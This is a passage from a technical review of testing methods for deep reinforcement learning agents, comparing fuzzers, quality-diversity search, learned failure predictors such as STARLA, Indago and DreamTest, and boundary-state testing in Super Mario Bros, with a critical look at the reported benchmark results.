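CureFuzz, the fuzzer that supplied the test runs for Delta, has a cheaper measure of novelty. It comes from He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, and uses the same pair of networks as Delta, a fixed random network T and a network P that learns to imitate it. The novelty i of an episode is the average of ‖T(s) − P(s)‖² over its states. CureFuzz selects configurations in proportion to the score

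E = e^(−αR) + e^(βi) + γd,

where R is the total reward and d is the distance between the final state of the original run and that of a run from a slightly altered start. The constants α, β and γ set the balance between the three terms. CureFuzz keeps a mutated configuration if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if it earns less reward than its parent.

In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found 658 failures and MDPFuzz found 126. But MDPFuzz still used its slow density calculation, and He and colleagues measured its overhead at 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.011 seconds for CureFuzz. So the comparison doesn't show whether CureFuzz searches better or only faster.

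SeqDivFuzz tries to save time for other tests by ending some episodes early. At fixed checkpoints, a neural network compares the agent's states so far with those of stored reference episodes, and SeqDivFuzz stops the episode if they look too similar. It can therefore miss a new kind of failure at the end of an episode that begins like many others.

Quality-diversity search looks for failures in as many different behaviours as possible. The tester chooses a few numbers that describe how the agent behaved in an episode. In Lunar Lander, for example, Mazouni and colleagues use the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. If b(x) is the behaviour that configuration x produces, the search tries to find, for every behaviour b,

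x* = argmin R(x) among all x with b(x) = b.

MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid, here 50 by 50. Each cell holds the configuration with the lowest reward found so far for that behaviour, and the algorithm mutates these configurations to fill or improve other cells. Novelty Search does not use reward and searches only for behaviours unlike those already found.

Mazouni and colleagues compared both with MDPFuzz and random testing, using 5,000 tests per run and ten runs per method. These are the differences from random testing in the number of failures found:

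| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

In Taxi, the agent drives around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger. MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty Search's results depended heavily on the choice of descriptors. On BipedalWalker, it found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more, depending on the pair of descriptors used.

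In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more grid cells with failures than random testing did, but the final states of those failures were up to 30% less spread out. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. The failures therefore look more diverse when the tester measures where the spacecraft first touched down than when the tester measures where it ended up.

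Because the descriptors use only visible behaviour, a tester could use the same grid for a model-free agent and a planner and compare which cells contain failures for each.

### Harder tasks first

Reward is a poor guide for generating test cases when the agent already performs well. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that every successful CartPole episode earns the same reward. In MDPFuzz, the sensitivity between any two successful runs is therefore zero, and a mutation of a successful run earns less only if it fails.

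Their method, Prior Random Testing, relies instead on what the tester knows about what makes the task difficult. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is in the middle with no velocity. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, it has a high initial velocity, and in CARLA, it has heavy traffic. The method combines this knowledge with an even spread of tests, in case the agent fails from an easier start.

Each new test goes where the existing tests are sparsest. Suppose one setting ranges from 0 to 1 and has been tested at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes at 1, the point farthest from all existing tests, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The one after that goes at 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. With several settings, the method finds the one with the largest gap and chooses a value in that gap. It then considers only the earlier tests with a similar value for that setting, and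 repeats the procedure for the remaining settings.

This procedure tends to try the ends of each range early. The tester therefore supplies a mapping that moves the ends to the values that should be hardest, such as the middle of the valley in Mountain Car. The method also adds some randomness. For a gap with midpoint m and half-width h, it draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and chooses

x = m + sign(2θ − 1) · |2θ − 1|^λ · h.

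If λ = 1, every point in the gap is equally likely, while a larger λ keeps the test closer to the midpoint. For example, in the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, θ = 0.75 gives 0.6 if λ = 1 and 0.525 if λ = 3. At the end of a range, the method uses one side of the same formula, so λ also reflects the tester's confidence that the chosen values are hard.

Across four benchmarks, Lin and colleagues report that their method took less than half the testing effort of random testing. Their main measure is the effort needed to find the first failure, which suits testers who want to know quickly whether an agent has a problem. A method that does well on this measure may not find the most failures in 12 hours. Harder tasks are also more likely to be infeasible. If a CartPole episode starts with the pole already falling fast, perhaps no policy could keep it upright, so the tester still has to check that the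 task was possible.

Prior Random Testing chooses its tests without using the agent's results, so the tester can generate all of them in advance and run several agents on the same tests. This makes the method convenient for comparing agents. A fuzzer adapts its tests to each agent, so two agents face different tests and their failure counts are harder to compare.

### Six methods on three agents

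Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five guided methods on three agents: DQN in Mountain Car, TQC in BipedalWalker and PPO in CARLA. They ran each method five times per agent, for 12 hours each time. The guided methods were MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, a quality-diversity method they call QDFuzz, and G-Model, which generates configurations with a diffusion model and rewards the model for configurations that lead to new final states. The initial pools contained 10,000 configurations for Mountain Car, 1,000 for BipedalWalker and 100 for CARLA.

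They counted a failure only if a second policy completed the task from the same configuration, to exclude infeasible tasks. The second policies failed in 0% of random tests in Mountain Car and BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA. A success by the second policy proves that the task was possible, as long as the environment behaved the same way both times. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that vehicles in CARLA choose their direction at intersections at random, which testers can't control, so the two policies may have faced different traffic. The check also discards any agent error that the second policy shares.

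The table gives the average number of unique failures, with their share of all tests in brackets:

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
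| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

Two failures count as different if either the starting configuration or the trajectory differs, so near-duplicates add to these totals.

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three agents, but only its lead on BipedalWalker is clear. In Mountain Car it found 2% more failures than random testing, which is within the variation between runs. In CARLA it found 134 more (85%), but the standard deviation across its five runs was about 160 failures (55% of the mean), so the difference is less than two standard errors. Random testing beat every other guided method in Mountain Car and BipedalWalker, so a paper that leaves out random testing can make a weak fuzzer look good.

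The MDPFuzz in this benchmark probably differs from the method that Pang and colleagues proposed, because Kang and colleagues seem to have dropped the density guidance. They cite the replication as their reason for using an updated version, which they describe as lightweight. Their version ran about 359,000 tests in 12 hours on BipedalWalker, compared with about 6,600 in the original paper, although the hardware also differed. If they did drop the density guidance, their version's success is evidence for guidance by reward and sensitivity.

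The ranking also depends on how long an episode takes. On BipedalWalker, 5.56% of QDFuzz's tests found a failure, the highest share of any method, but QDFuzz ran only 132,000 tests. In CARLA the simulator took up most of the time, and every method ran about 2,000 tests. An agent that plans before every action would also make episodes slow, so for testing one, failures per test are probably a better guide than failures found in 12 hours.

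Kang and colleagues then measured diversity by grouping the failures into clusters, either by configuration (input diversity) or by trajectory (output diversity). Each cell gives input diversity followed by output diversity:

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
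| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |

In one passage, Kang and colleagues say SeqDivFuzz has the highest output diversity on BipedalWalker, at 8, but their table lists 8.0 as its input diversity and 2.0 as its output diversity. The figure also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 75% of the mean.

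The clustering method needs at least two clusters, so 2.0 is probably the lowest possible score. Random testing comes close to the best output diversity on BipedalWalker. In CARLA, MDPFuzz has the lowest output diversity despite finding the most failures. These scores are hard to compare across methods because the clusters come from very different numbers of failures, ranging from 97 to 11,945 on BipedalWalker.

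### Why CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures

On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every run, although the number of tests varied. The initial pool also contained 1,000 configurations, so presumably the implementation removes a starting configuration once it has led to a failure and stops when none are left. Kang and colleagues report that CureFuzz prunes its pool aggressively and ran out of configurations within eight hours, but they don't explain why it found exactly 1,000 failures.

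A later experiment supports this guess. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent six times, each time on the failures found by a different method, and then ran all the methods again. CureFuzz found between 785 and 804 failures in each of the seven agents (the original and the six retrained ones), while QDFuzz found between 496 and 2,487. CureFuzz's count barely changed from agent to agent, which suggests that the pool limited it.

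Other evidence fits this explanation less well. He and colleagues' published pseudocode never removes a configuration, and in Mountain Car CureFuzz stopped at 1,045 failures with a pool of 10,000. Kang and colleagues also report almost no overlap between the initial seeds from which different methods reached failures. If CureFuzz had succeeded from all 1,000 shared starting configurations, every other method would overlap with it. Kang and colleagues may have compared the mutated configurations instead, but those would rarely match exactly anyway, so the lack of overlap would be weak evidence that the methods find different problems. Repeating the test with 2,000 starting configurations would help settle the question, since the failure count should double if the pool size limits it.

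### Retraining on the failures

The retraining experiment also shows why the number of failures a fuzzer finds is a poor measure of repair. After Kang and colleagues retrained the agent on the failures QDFuzz had found, a new QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer. Yet on 1,000 held-out random configurations, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. They counted 1.5% of those configurations as regressions, which the agent had handled before retraining. So retraining fixed about 12 of the 16 original failures in the held-out set and introduced about 15 new ones.

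Random testing found 47.8% more failures in the agent after it was retrained on the failures CureFuzz had found. Only retraining on the failures SeqDivFuzz had found produced an agent in which all six methods found fewer failures, with reductions of 2% to 80%.

Kang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a coming fall from 25 steps of observations and actions, with at least 93% accuracy even on failures from a different fuzzer. However, the failure examples were the last 25 steps before each fall, when the robot may already have been toppling, so we can infer little about how early such a warning could come.

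### What the benchmark cannot separate

All three agents in the benchmark are model-free, so it provides no evidence about agents that plan or learn a world model. It also cannot isolate the effect of the action space. Mountain Car has discrete actions and the other two tasks have continuous ones, but the training algorithm, the task itself, the size of the initial pool and the time per episode also differ. The fuzzers mutate 1 setting in Mountain Car, 15 in BipedalWalker and 63 in CARLA.

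MDPFuzz's lead over random testing grows from 2% to 49% to 85% across the three tasks, and any of these differences between the tasks could be the reason. The number of settings alone might explain the growth, since 627,000 random draws can cover a single starting position very densely, but 2,400 draws leave most combinations of 63 settings untested.

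## Searching with a learned predictor of failure

A fuzzer has to run the agent to find out whether a configuration makes it fail. An episode can take 20 seconds in a simulator or several minutes on a real robot, and most of the testing time goes on episodes that the agent completes without trouble. A surrogate is a learned model that quickly predicts whether the agent will fail. The tester uses it to score thousands of configurations and runs the agent only on those with the highest scores. The tester reports a failure only if it happens when the agent is run, so a wrong prediction can waste an episode or miss a failure, but it can't lead to a false report.

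As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent fails on 100 of 10,000 configurations and each episode takes 20 seconds. Running them all would take 56 hours. Instead, a surrogate scores all 10,000 in ten seconds, and the tester runs the 500 with the highest scores, which takes 2.8 hours. If 60 of those runs fail, the tester has found 60 of the 100 failures, while 500 random tests would have found about five.

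The precision of the surrogate is the share of the chosen tests that fail, here 12%. If the agent's failure rate is p, random testing needs 1/p episodes per failure on average and the surrogate needs 1/precision, so it reduces the number of episodes by a factor of

precision / p,

which is 12 in this example. Because precision can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1/p. A perfect surrogate would save a factor of 100 here, but only 3 for an agent that fails a third of the time. This explains much of the enormous variation in reported savings. The formula also leaves out the time needed to train the surrogate, which can outweigh the saving when episodes are short.

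### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A predictor of failure needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore use records from training, when early versions of the agent failed often. They train a predictor f(x) on these records to estimate the probability that the agent fails on configuration x. The tester then draws a large batch of random configurations, runs the agent on the one with the highest f(x), and repeats. This method needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in the driving task, and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task.

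The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions, only less often. The predicted probabilities can be far too high, as long as they rank the configurations roughly correctly. The assumption is wrong if training creates a new weakness. For example, a driving agent that learns to go faster may start to miss bends that it used to take slowly, and the predictor would have no earlier failures of this kind to learn from.

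To estimate the failure rate from these steered tests, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling. If the tester draws n configurations from a distribution Q instead of the original P_X, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ c_i · P_X(x_i) / Q(x_i),

where c_i is 1 if the agent fails on x_i and 0 otherwise. If Q makes a configuration 50 times more likely than P_X does, a failure there counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, provided Q can produce every configuration on which the agent might fail. If f is accurate, the estimate varies least when Q is proportional to P_X(x)·√f(x). But if f is close to zero around a real weakness, the tester will probably never draw a configuration there, and most estimates will be too low.

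### STARLA: recombining episodes

STARLA (Zolfagharian et al.) searches over whole episodes instead of configurations. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines and mutates the better ones, and drops the rest. To combine two episodes, STARLA picks a point in one, finds a state in the other to which the agent assigns similar action values, and joins the start of each episode to the end of the other. To mutate an episode, it slightly changes one state and runs the agent from there. A joined episode may be physically impossible, so STARLA checks the final candidates by running them.

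Three scores guide the search: a low total reward, a high predicted probability of failure, and low certainty. Certainty is the average gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the next most likely one. A small gap suggests that a slight change could make the agent choose a different action.

The failure predictor is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its input records which groups of states occur in an episode. States belong to the same group if their action values fall into the same buckets. For CartPole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on episodes sampled from 1,500 runs of the final agent and 611 training episodes, favouring later training episodes because they better reflect the final policy. Accuracy depended heavily on the bucket width. With a width of 0.005, the roughly 250,000 states fell into 195,073 groups and the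 forest was 63% accurate, no better than always predicting success. With a width of 1, there were 1,035 groups and accuracy was 97%. With a width of 100, there were only four groups and accuracy fell to 77%.

STARLA's forest receives the states of the whole episode, including the last ones, when a cart about to leave the track is easy to recognise. The 97% therefore does not mean that STARLA can predict a failure from the start of an episode. Predicting failure is much harder for a surrogate that receives only the configuration.

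With equal numbers of episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures in CartPole, 32% more than the 1,789 that random testing found. In a modified Mountain Car, where the car fails by crossing the left border, STARLA found 19.5% more. If the budget includes the random episodes that STARLA needs for its first population, these leads shrink to 25% and 11%. However, the CartPole agent was weak and failed in about 33% of episodes under random testing, so even a perfect method could have found only about three times as many failures as random testing did.

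Some of STARLA's failures may also depend on a false observation. If the agent departs from the stored episode during the final check, STARLA tries to steer it back by showing it the stored state instead of the actual one. This resembles the adversarial attacks that Zolfagharian and colleagues criticise. They reply that the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94% of such cases in CartPole and 99% in Mountain Car. But cosine distance ignores magnitude, so it would be zero even if the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed were all twice as large in one state as in the other.

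STARLA's results also help to explain failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees on them to extract rules, which had a median precision of 98.75% in CartPole. One rule describes a cart near the right border with its pole leaning sharply to the right. To keep the pole from falling, the agent has to push the cart further right, over the border.

### Indago: learning from configurations and outcomes

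Biagiola and Tonella (2023) return to predicting failure from the configuration alone in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. Their tool, Indago, trains a small neural network on the configurations and outcomes of the agent's training episodes. It leaves out the earliest episodes, when the agent acts almost at random and fails in nearly every configuration, and gives failures extra weight because they are rare in the rest.

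Biagiola and Tonella tested three agents: one that parks a car among other vehicles, one that keeps a humanoid walking, and one that drives around a track using camera images. The classifier's precision (the share of flagged configurations that did lead to failure) was 24% in Parking, 62% in Humanoid and 25% in Driving, and it recognised 17%, 48% and 12% of the failures, respectively. They argue that a search can still use such a classifier, because the search needs only a direction in which to move.

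Uesato and colleagues pick the best of a random batch, whereas Indago alters a configuration step by step to raise its predicted probability of failure. The classifier's gradient shows which setting affects the prediction most and in which direction. For example, Indago shifts the parked car's starting position slightly to the left if that change raises the prediction most. Hill climbing improves one configuration at a time, while the genetic algorithm evolves a population. Both work best when they start from configurations on which the agent failed in training.

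The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Re-running old training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because its failures are more varied. The genetic version's 42 Driving failures mostly follow similar trajectories. In Parking, both versions did worse than re-running failures already in the training log. Since Indago starts from those failures and the table doesn't exclude repeats, some of the failures it reports may also come from the log.

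To check whether the failures were avoidable, Biagiola and Tonella trained the agents further on the failing configurations. Each agent learned to complete them.

If the log contains few failures, a surrogate can instead learn to predict how close the agent came to failing. In Driving, for example, it can predict the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. Biagiola and Tonella tried this on agents trained in easier environments. Re-running old failures on these agents found only one or two new failures per 100 tests. Searching with this surrogate found 3 failures in Parking, 12 in Humanoid and 10 in Driving, while searching with the ordinary classifier found 3 in each.

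### DreamTest: simulating the episode first

A surrogate that predicts the outcome directly from the configuration uses no data from the steps in between. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the observations, actions and rewards logged at every step. It trains a world model on these records and uses it to simulate the episode that a new configuration would produce. Only the tester has a world model, as the three agents in the experiments are model-free.

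DreamTest simulates an episode as follows:

1. Convert the configuration c into a starting internal state, part of which is random, so that the same configuration can lead to different episodes.
2. Predict the agent's next action from that state. This part of the model learns to copy the actions in the log, so DreamTest never has to call the agent.
3. Predict the next internal state from the action and the configuration.
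4. Predict d̂, the probability that the episode ends at this step, and ŷ, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely that ending is to be a failure.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a fixed horizon.

DreamTest runs K such simulations and calculates the score

s(c) = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t S_{k,t−1} · d̂_{k,t} · ŷ_{k,t},

where k numbers the simulations and t the steps. S_{k,t−1} is the probability that simulation k is still running after step t − 1, which is the product of (1 − d̂) over all the steps so far. Multiplying it by d̂_{k,t} gives the probability that the episode ends exactly at step t. The inner sum therefore averages the failure predictions over the possible end times, and the outer sum averages over the simulations. Any probability left when a simulation stops goes to its last step.

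For example, an invented three-step simulation might have d̂ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 and ŷ = 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The episode ends at step 1 with probability 0.1 and at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Step 3 gets the remaining 0.45. The score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.56. DreamTest trains the model on extra failures, so the scores are not true probabilities and are used only to rank configurations.

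Xu and colleagues used the same kinds of task as Biagiola and Tonella, though they call the Driving task DonkeyCar. They compared DreamTest with Indago's predictors and three classical statistical models. They measured prediction by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all possible cut-off scores. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the failure rate. They measured search by counting the novel failures found in 50 tests, where a failure is novel if its configuration doesn't match that of any failure in the log.

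| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| AUPRC, best other surrogate | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| AUPRC, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Gain in prediction | 97% | 12% | 39% |
| Novel failures, best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Novel failures, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gain in novel failures | 29% | 22% | 79% |

Neither gain in Humanoid is statistically significant. The 97% gain in Parking brings AUPRC to only 0.12, so most of the configurations DreamTest ranks highly are harmless. The novel-failure results come from averaging ten separately trained models and taking the best of three search methods for each surrogate. With a single model, DreamTest found 10.2 novel failures in Parking, compared with 5.4 for its best rival, but in Humanoid the difference was only 12.7 to 11.7.

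Simulating the episode matters most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. Xu and colleagues tested this by keeping the trained world model but predicting failure directly from its representation of the configuration, without simulating the episode. In DonkeyCar, AUPRC against the logged outcomes fell from 0.393 to 0.177. In Humanoid, it barely changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

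Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one novel failure in Parking and DonkeyCar. Fifty tests are hardly enough for a fuzzer to fill its first pool, so this result is weak evidence of how fuzzers would do with a normal budget. The DonkeyCar result is also odd, because at a failure rate of 12.8%, 50 random tests should find about six failures. The logged configurations may be harder than those the generator now produces, in which case 12.8% isn't the failure rate of random tests.

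Xu and colleagues count failures per simulator run, not per hour. One world model takes about 20 minutes to train for Parking or Humanoid, so ten take 200 minutes if trained one after another. In the faster of these two tasks, choosing and running 50 tests took about two minutes. At that speed, a tester could run 5,000 random tests in 200 minutes and would find at least 50 failures. DreamTest makes more sense when episodes are slow or expensive, or when the tester can reuse the models for many searches.

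### Failures that are no longer failures

The training log contains results from earlier versions of the agent, so some of its labels are wrong for the final agent. Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 Parking configurations with the final agent. About 60% of the recorded failures (71) now passed and 20 recorded successes now failed, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

In Humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, so the failure rate fell only from 7.0% to 6.6%. Chance would produce a similar balance. In DonkeyCar, the rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Biagiola and Tonella describe both simulators as non-deterministic, and Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't separate changes in the agent from luck.

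A stale failure can still be useful for training a surrogate, because a configuration that defeated a weaker agent may lie close to one that defeats the final agent. The method of Uesato and colleagues depends on such failures. Stale labels do more harm when researchers use them to judge a surrogate, because predictions of failures that no longer happen then count as correct. DreamTest's gains in prediction would have been 111%, 18% and 49% against the original labels, instead of 97%, 12% and 39%.

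Old failures can also inflate the results of a search that starts from them. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar, the search found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. This casts doubt on the 42 Driving failures that Indago found with the same kind of search.

### Access, and whether a planner would fit

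None of these designs needs the agent's parameters, but they all need more than a strict black-box tester would have. All the agents were model-free, so the last column of the table comes from analysis rather than testing.

| Design | Extra access | Use on an agent that plans at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | configurations and outcomes from training | should work if the agent learned by training |
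| STARLA | action values and probabilities, some training episodes | possible for tree search with discrete actions, but not for TD-MPC2 without a redesign |
| Indago | configurations and outcomes from training | should work if the agent learned by training |
| DreamTest | observations, actions and rewards at every training step | possible, but the planner's actions may be hard to copy |

A planner that is given its model and learns nothing has no training log. The tester could create weaker versions by reducing the planner's search budget, then train the surrogate on their failures. This would help only if a shallow search fails in the same situations as a deep one. A planner that does have a log may have used a smaller search budget in training than after deployment, which could make some of the log's labels stale for another reason.

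STARLA needs a value for every action to group states. A tree search calculates such values for the moves it considers, but they change with the search budget, so the same state could be put in different groups. TD-MPC2 chooses from a continuous range of actions, so it has no finite list of actions to compare.

DreamTest would have to predict the result of a planner's search without doing the search. Randomness in the planner's actions is also a problem, because DreamTest's action predictor minimises squared error and so learns the average action. If a planner passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average action leads straight into the obstacle, and DreamTest would predict crashes that never happen.

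A tester who reuses an agent's own world model, such as DreamerV3's, as the surrogate may miss failures caused by that model's errors. If the agent learned a bad policy because its model wrongly predicted that a manoeuvre was safe, the surrogate would make the same wrong prediction and rank the failure as harmless. A separately trained surrogate could still miss the failure, but it would be less likely to share the error.

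## How testing changes between discrete and continuous spaces

Most test methods rely on the same few operations, such as altering a configuration or checking whether the agent has been in a state before. If the values are discrete, the tester can list every option and check whether two values are equal. Continuous values can't all be listed and are almost never exactly equal, so the tester has to decide how close two values must be to count as the same.

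| Operation | Discrete values | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a configuration | swap one category for another | add a small number within a set limit |
| Recognise a visited state | check for equality | divide the range into bins, or group similar states into clusters |
| Measure coverage | count distinct states or combinations | count the bins or clusters visited |
| Disturb an action | replace it with another from the list | add a deviation within a set limit |
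| Compare two agents | share of states where they choose the same action | average distance between their actions |

One task can need both columns, as Mountain Car does with its continuous states and discrete actions.

### Altering a configuration

A BipedalWalker track has 15 sections with four possible values each, so 15 × 3 = 45 other tracks differ from it in exactly one section. A tester can run all 45 to find out whether changing any single section makes a deterministic agent fail.

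For a continuous setting x, the tester draws a step Δ between −ε and ε and tries x + Δ. In Mountain Car, an agent that succeeds from many starting positions near −0.47 might still fail from one between them. The limit ε also has to suit each setting. Position in Mountain Car spans 1.8 units and velocity only 0.14, so a step of 0.05 is 3% of the position range but 36% of the velocity range. Expressing the step as a share of each range avoids this problem.

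A discrete setting can look continuous when its categories are coded as numbers. BipedalWalker, for example, codes flat ground as 0, a stump as 1 and a pit as 3. The order is arbitrary, but if a tester changes the codes by adding random numbers, a stump counts as a smaller change from flat ground than a pit does. If the tester then rounds the result, adding 0.3 leaves the code unchanged. Swapping one category for another avoids both problems. Small steps make sense for a setting with a real order, such as the number of vehicles on a road.

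### Recognising states and measuring coverage

In a board game, the tester can store every position and check whether a new one is already there. This doesn't work with continuous states. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, recorded between 210,000 and 560,000 steps in each of four control tasks and never saw the same state twice. A search that relied on exact equality could not detect that it was returning to the same areas, and its coverage score would only count steps.

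Bins solve this but introduce some arbitrary borders. With 100 bins per dimension, each bin for Mountain Car's position is 0.018 wide. The positions −0.4801 and −0.4799 fall into different bins, while −0.479 and −0.463 share one. Wider bins separate fewer states in which the agent behaves the same, but they merge more states in which it behaves differently.

Dividing each dimension of the observation into 100 bins gives 100^d cells for d dimensions. Mountain Car's observation has two numbers, which give 10^4 cells, and a tester could largely fill them. BipedalWalker's has 24 numbers, which give 10^48 cells, so a billion steps would reach at most one cell in 10^39. Even two bins per number would give about 17 million cells. Many cells also represent physically impossible states, so the tester doesn't know how many the agent could reach.

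Testers can make this manageable by covering only pairs of values. The 24 numbers form 276 pairs, and 100 bins per number give 10,000 cells for each pair, or 2.76 million cells overall. Pairwise coverage can miss failures that require a particular combination of three or more values. Testers can also keep only a few descriptors of behaviour, as MAP-Elites does with its 50-by-50 grid.

A tester with white-box access could avoid binning the states by measuring how many of the agent's artificial neurons the tests activate. But in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber report that higher neuron coverage doesn't necessarily help and might even be harmful. They say that how to decide when a policy has been tested enough is an open question.

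### Disturbing actions and comparing agents

Some tests interfere with the agent while it acts, for instance to imitate a faulty motor. In the discrete version of Mountain Car, if the agent chooses to push right, the tester can replace that action only with coasting or pushing left. The tester can choose how often to interfere but has little control over how strongly. If the action a is continuous, the tester can replace it with a + δ and choose both the size and the frequency of the deviation δ. In either case, a failure may not be the agent's error, because the environment carried out an action the agent didn't choose.

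A tester can compare two agents with discrete actions by giving both the same states and counting how often they choose the same action. With continuous actions, this method would count outputs of 0.500 and 0.501 as a disagreement, so the tester needs to measure the distance between the actions instead. Neither measure shows whether a difference in actions affects performance. In Mountain Car, for example, coasting for one step instead of pushing may barely affect how well an agent does.

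Comparing results avoids this problem. Delta compares only the total rewards of two runs, so He and colleagues could use the same comparison for both discrete and continuous actions.

### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

When an agent has only a few actions to choose from, a tester can search for the exact places where one action decides whether it succeeds or fails. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* for double-DQN agents that play Super Mario Bros., a game in which the player runs and jumps past pits and enemies.

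First, a depth-first search finds any sequence of moves that completes the level, without involving the agent. The search tries a move, continues from the resulting state, and backtracks to try another move if Mario dies or every continuation fails. The route that reaches the goal is the reference trace.

Boundary states are the states on this route where the search had to backtrack. A state is bad if every policy leads from it to an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action can lead from it to a bad state. For example, the edge of a pit is a boundary state if jumping clears the pit and running on means falling in.

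Because a move can have random results, the search repeats it

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

times, where p is the probability of the least likely result and c is the desired confidence. For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, n is 22. Tappler and colleagues present this as enough to observe every possible result with probability c, but the formula covers only one particular result. If a move has ten equally likely results, 22 repetitions reveal all ten only about 30% of the time.

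For the safety tests, Tappler and colleagues replay the reference trace up to a boundary state and then let the agent play for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies in that time. They ran each test ten times and built three sets of tests:

- The simple set starts the agent at each boundary state.
- The interval set also starts it slightly earlier and later on the reference trace.
- The action-coverage set goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every possible sequence of k moves before the agent takes over.

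In the simple set, the reference trace shows that survival was possible from every starting point. The action-coverage set doesn't guarantee that survival is possible, because some sequences may leave Mario falling into a pit when the agent takes over. Tappler and colleagues discard a test only if the replayed moves consistently end the episode by themselves, so some of the failures they count may have been unavoidable.

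After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with only two moves, running right and jumping right, failed about 10% of the simple tests, while the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. Tappler and colleagues suggest that a larger action space may make agents less robust. But both agents trained for the same number of episodes, so the agent with more moves had less practice with each one. On the game's second level, even the two-move agent failed nearly every time at several boundary states.

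Agents that earned more reward tended to fail less often, but neither measure could replace the other. Across agents at four stages of training, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7. Among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, however, the safest one earned the least reward.

Tappler and colleagues also tested performance from a wide range of states. A genetic algorithm altered the reference trace by inserting, removing, changing or appending up to 15 moves at a time, and sometimes joined parts of two traces. It favoured traces that earned high reward and visited new states. Their printed formula for new states instead counts old states the trace missed, presumably because of a misprint.

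They then replayed the first 20 moves of a fuzzed trace, let the agent finish the level, and compared its reward with the trace's. They repeated this with the first 40 moves, the first 60, and so on. When the agents took over early in the level, only the two-move agent with 80,000 training episodes did better than the fuzzed traces. The search took a few minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing a few hours, while training had taken several days on a computing cluster.

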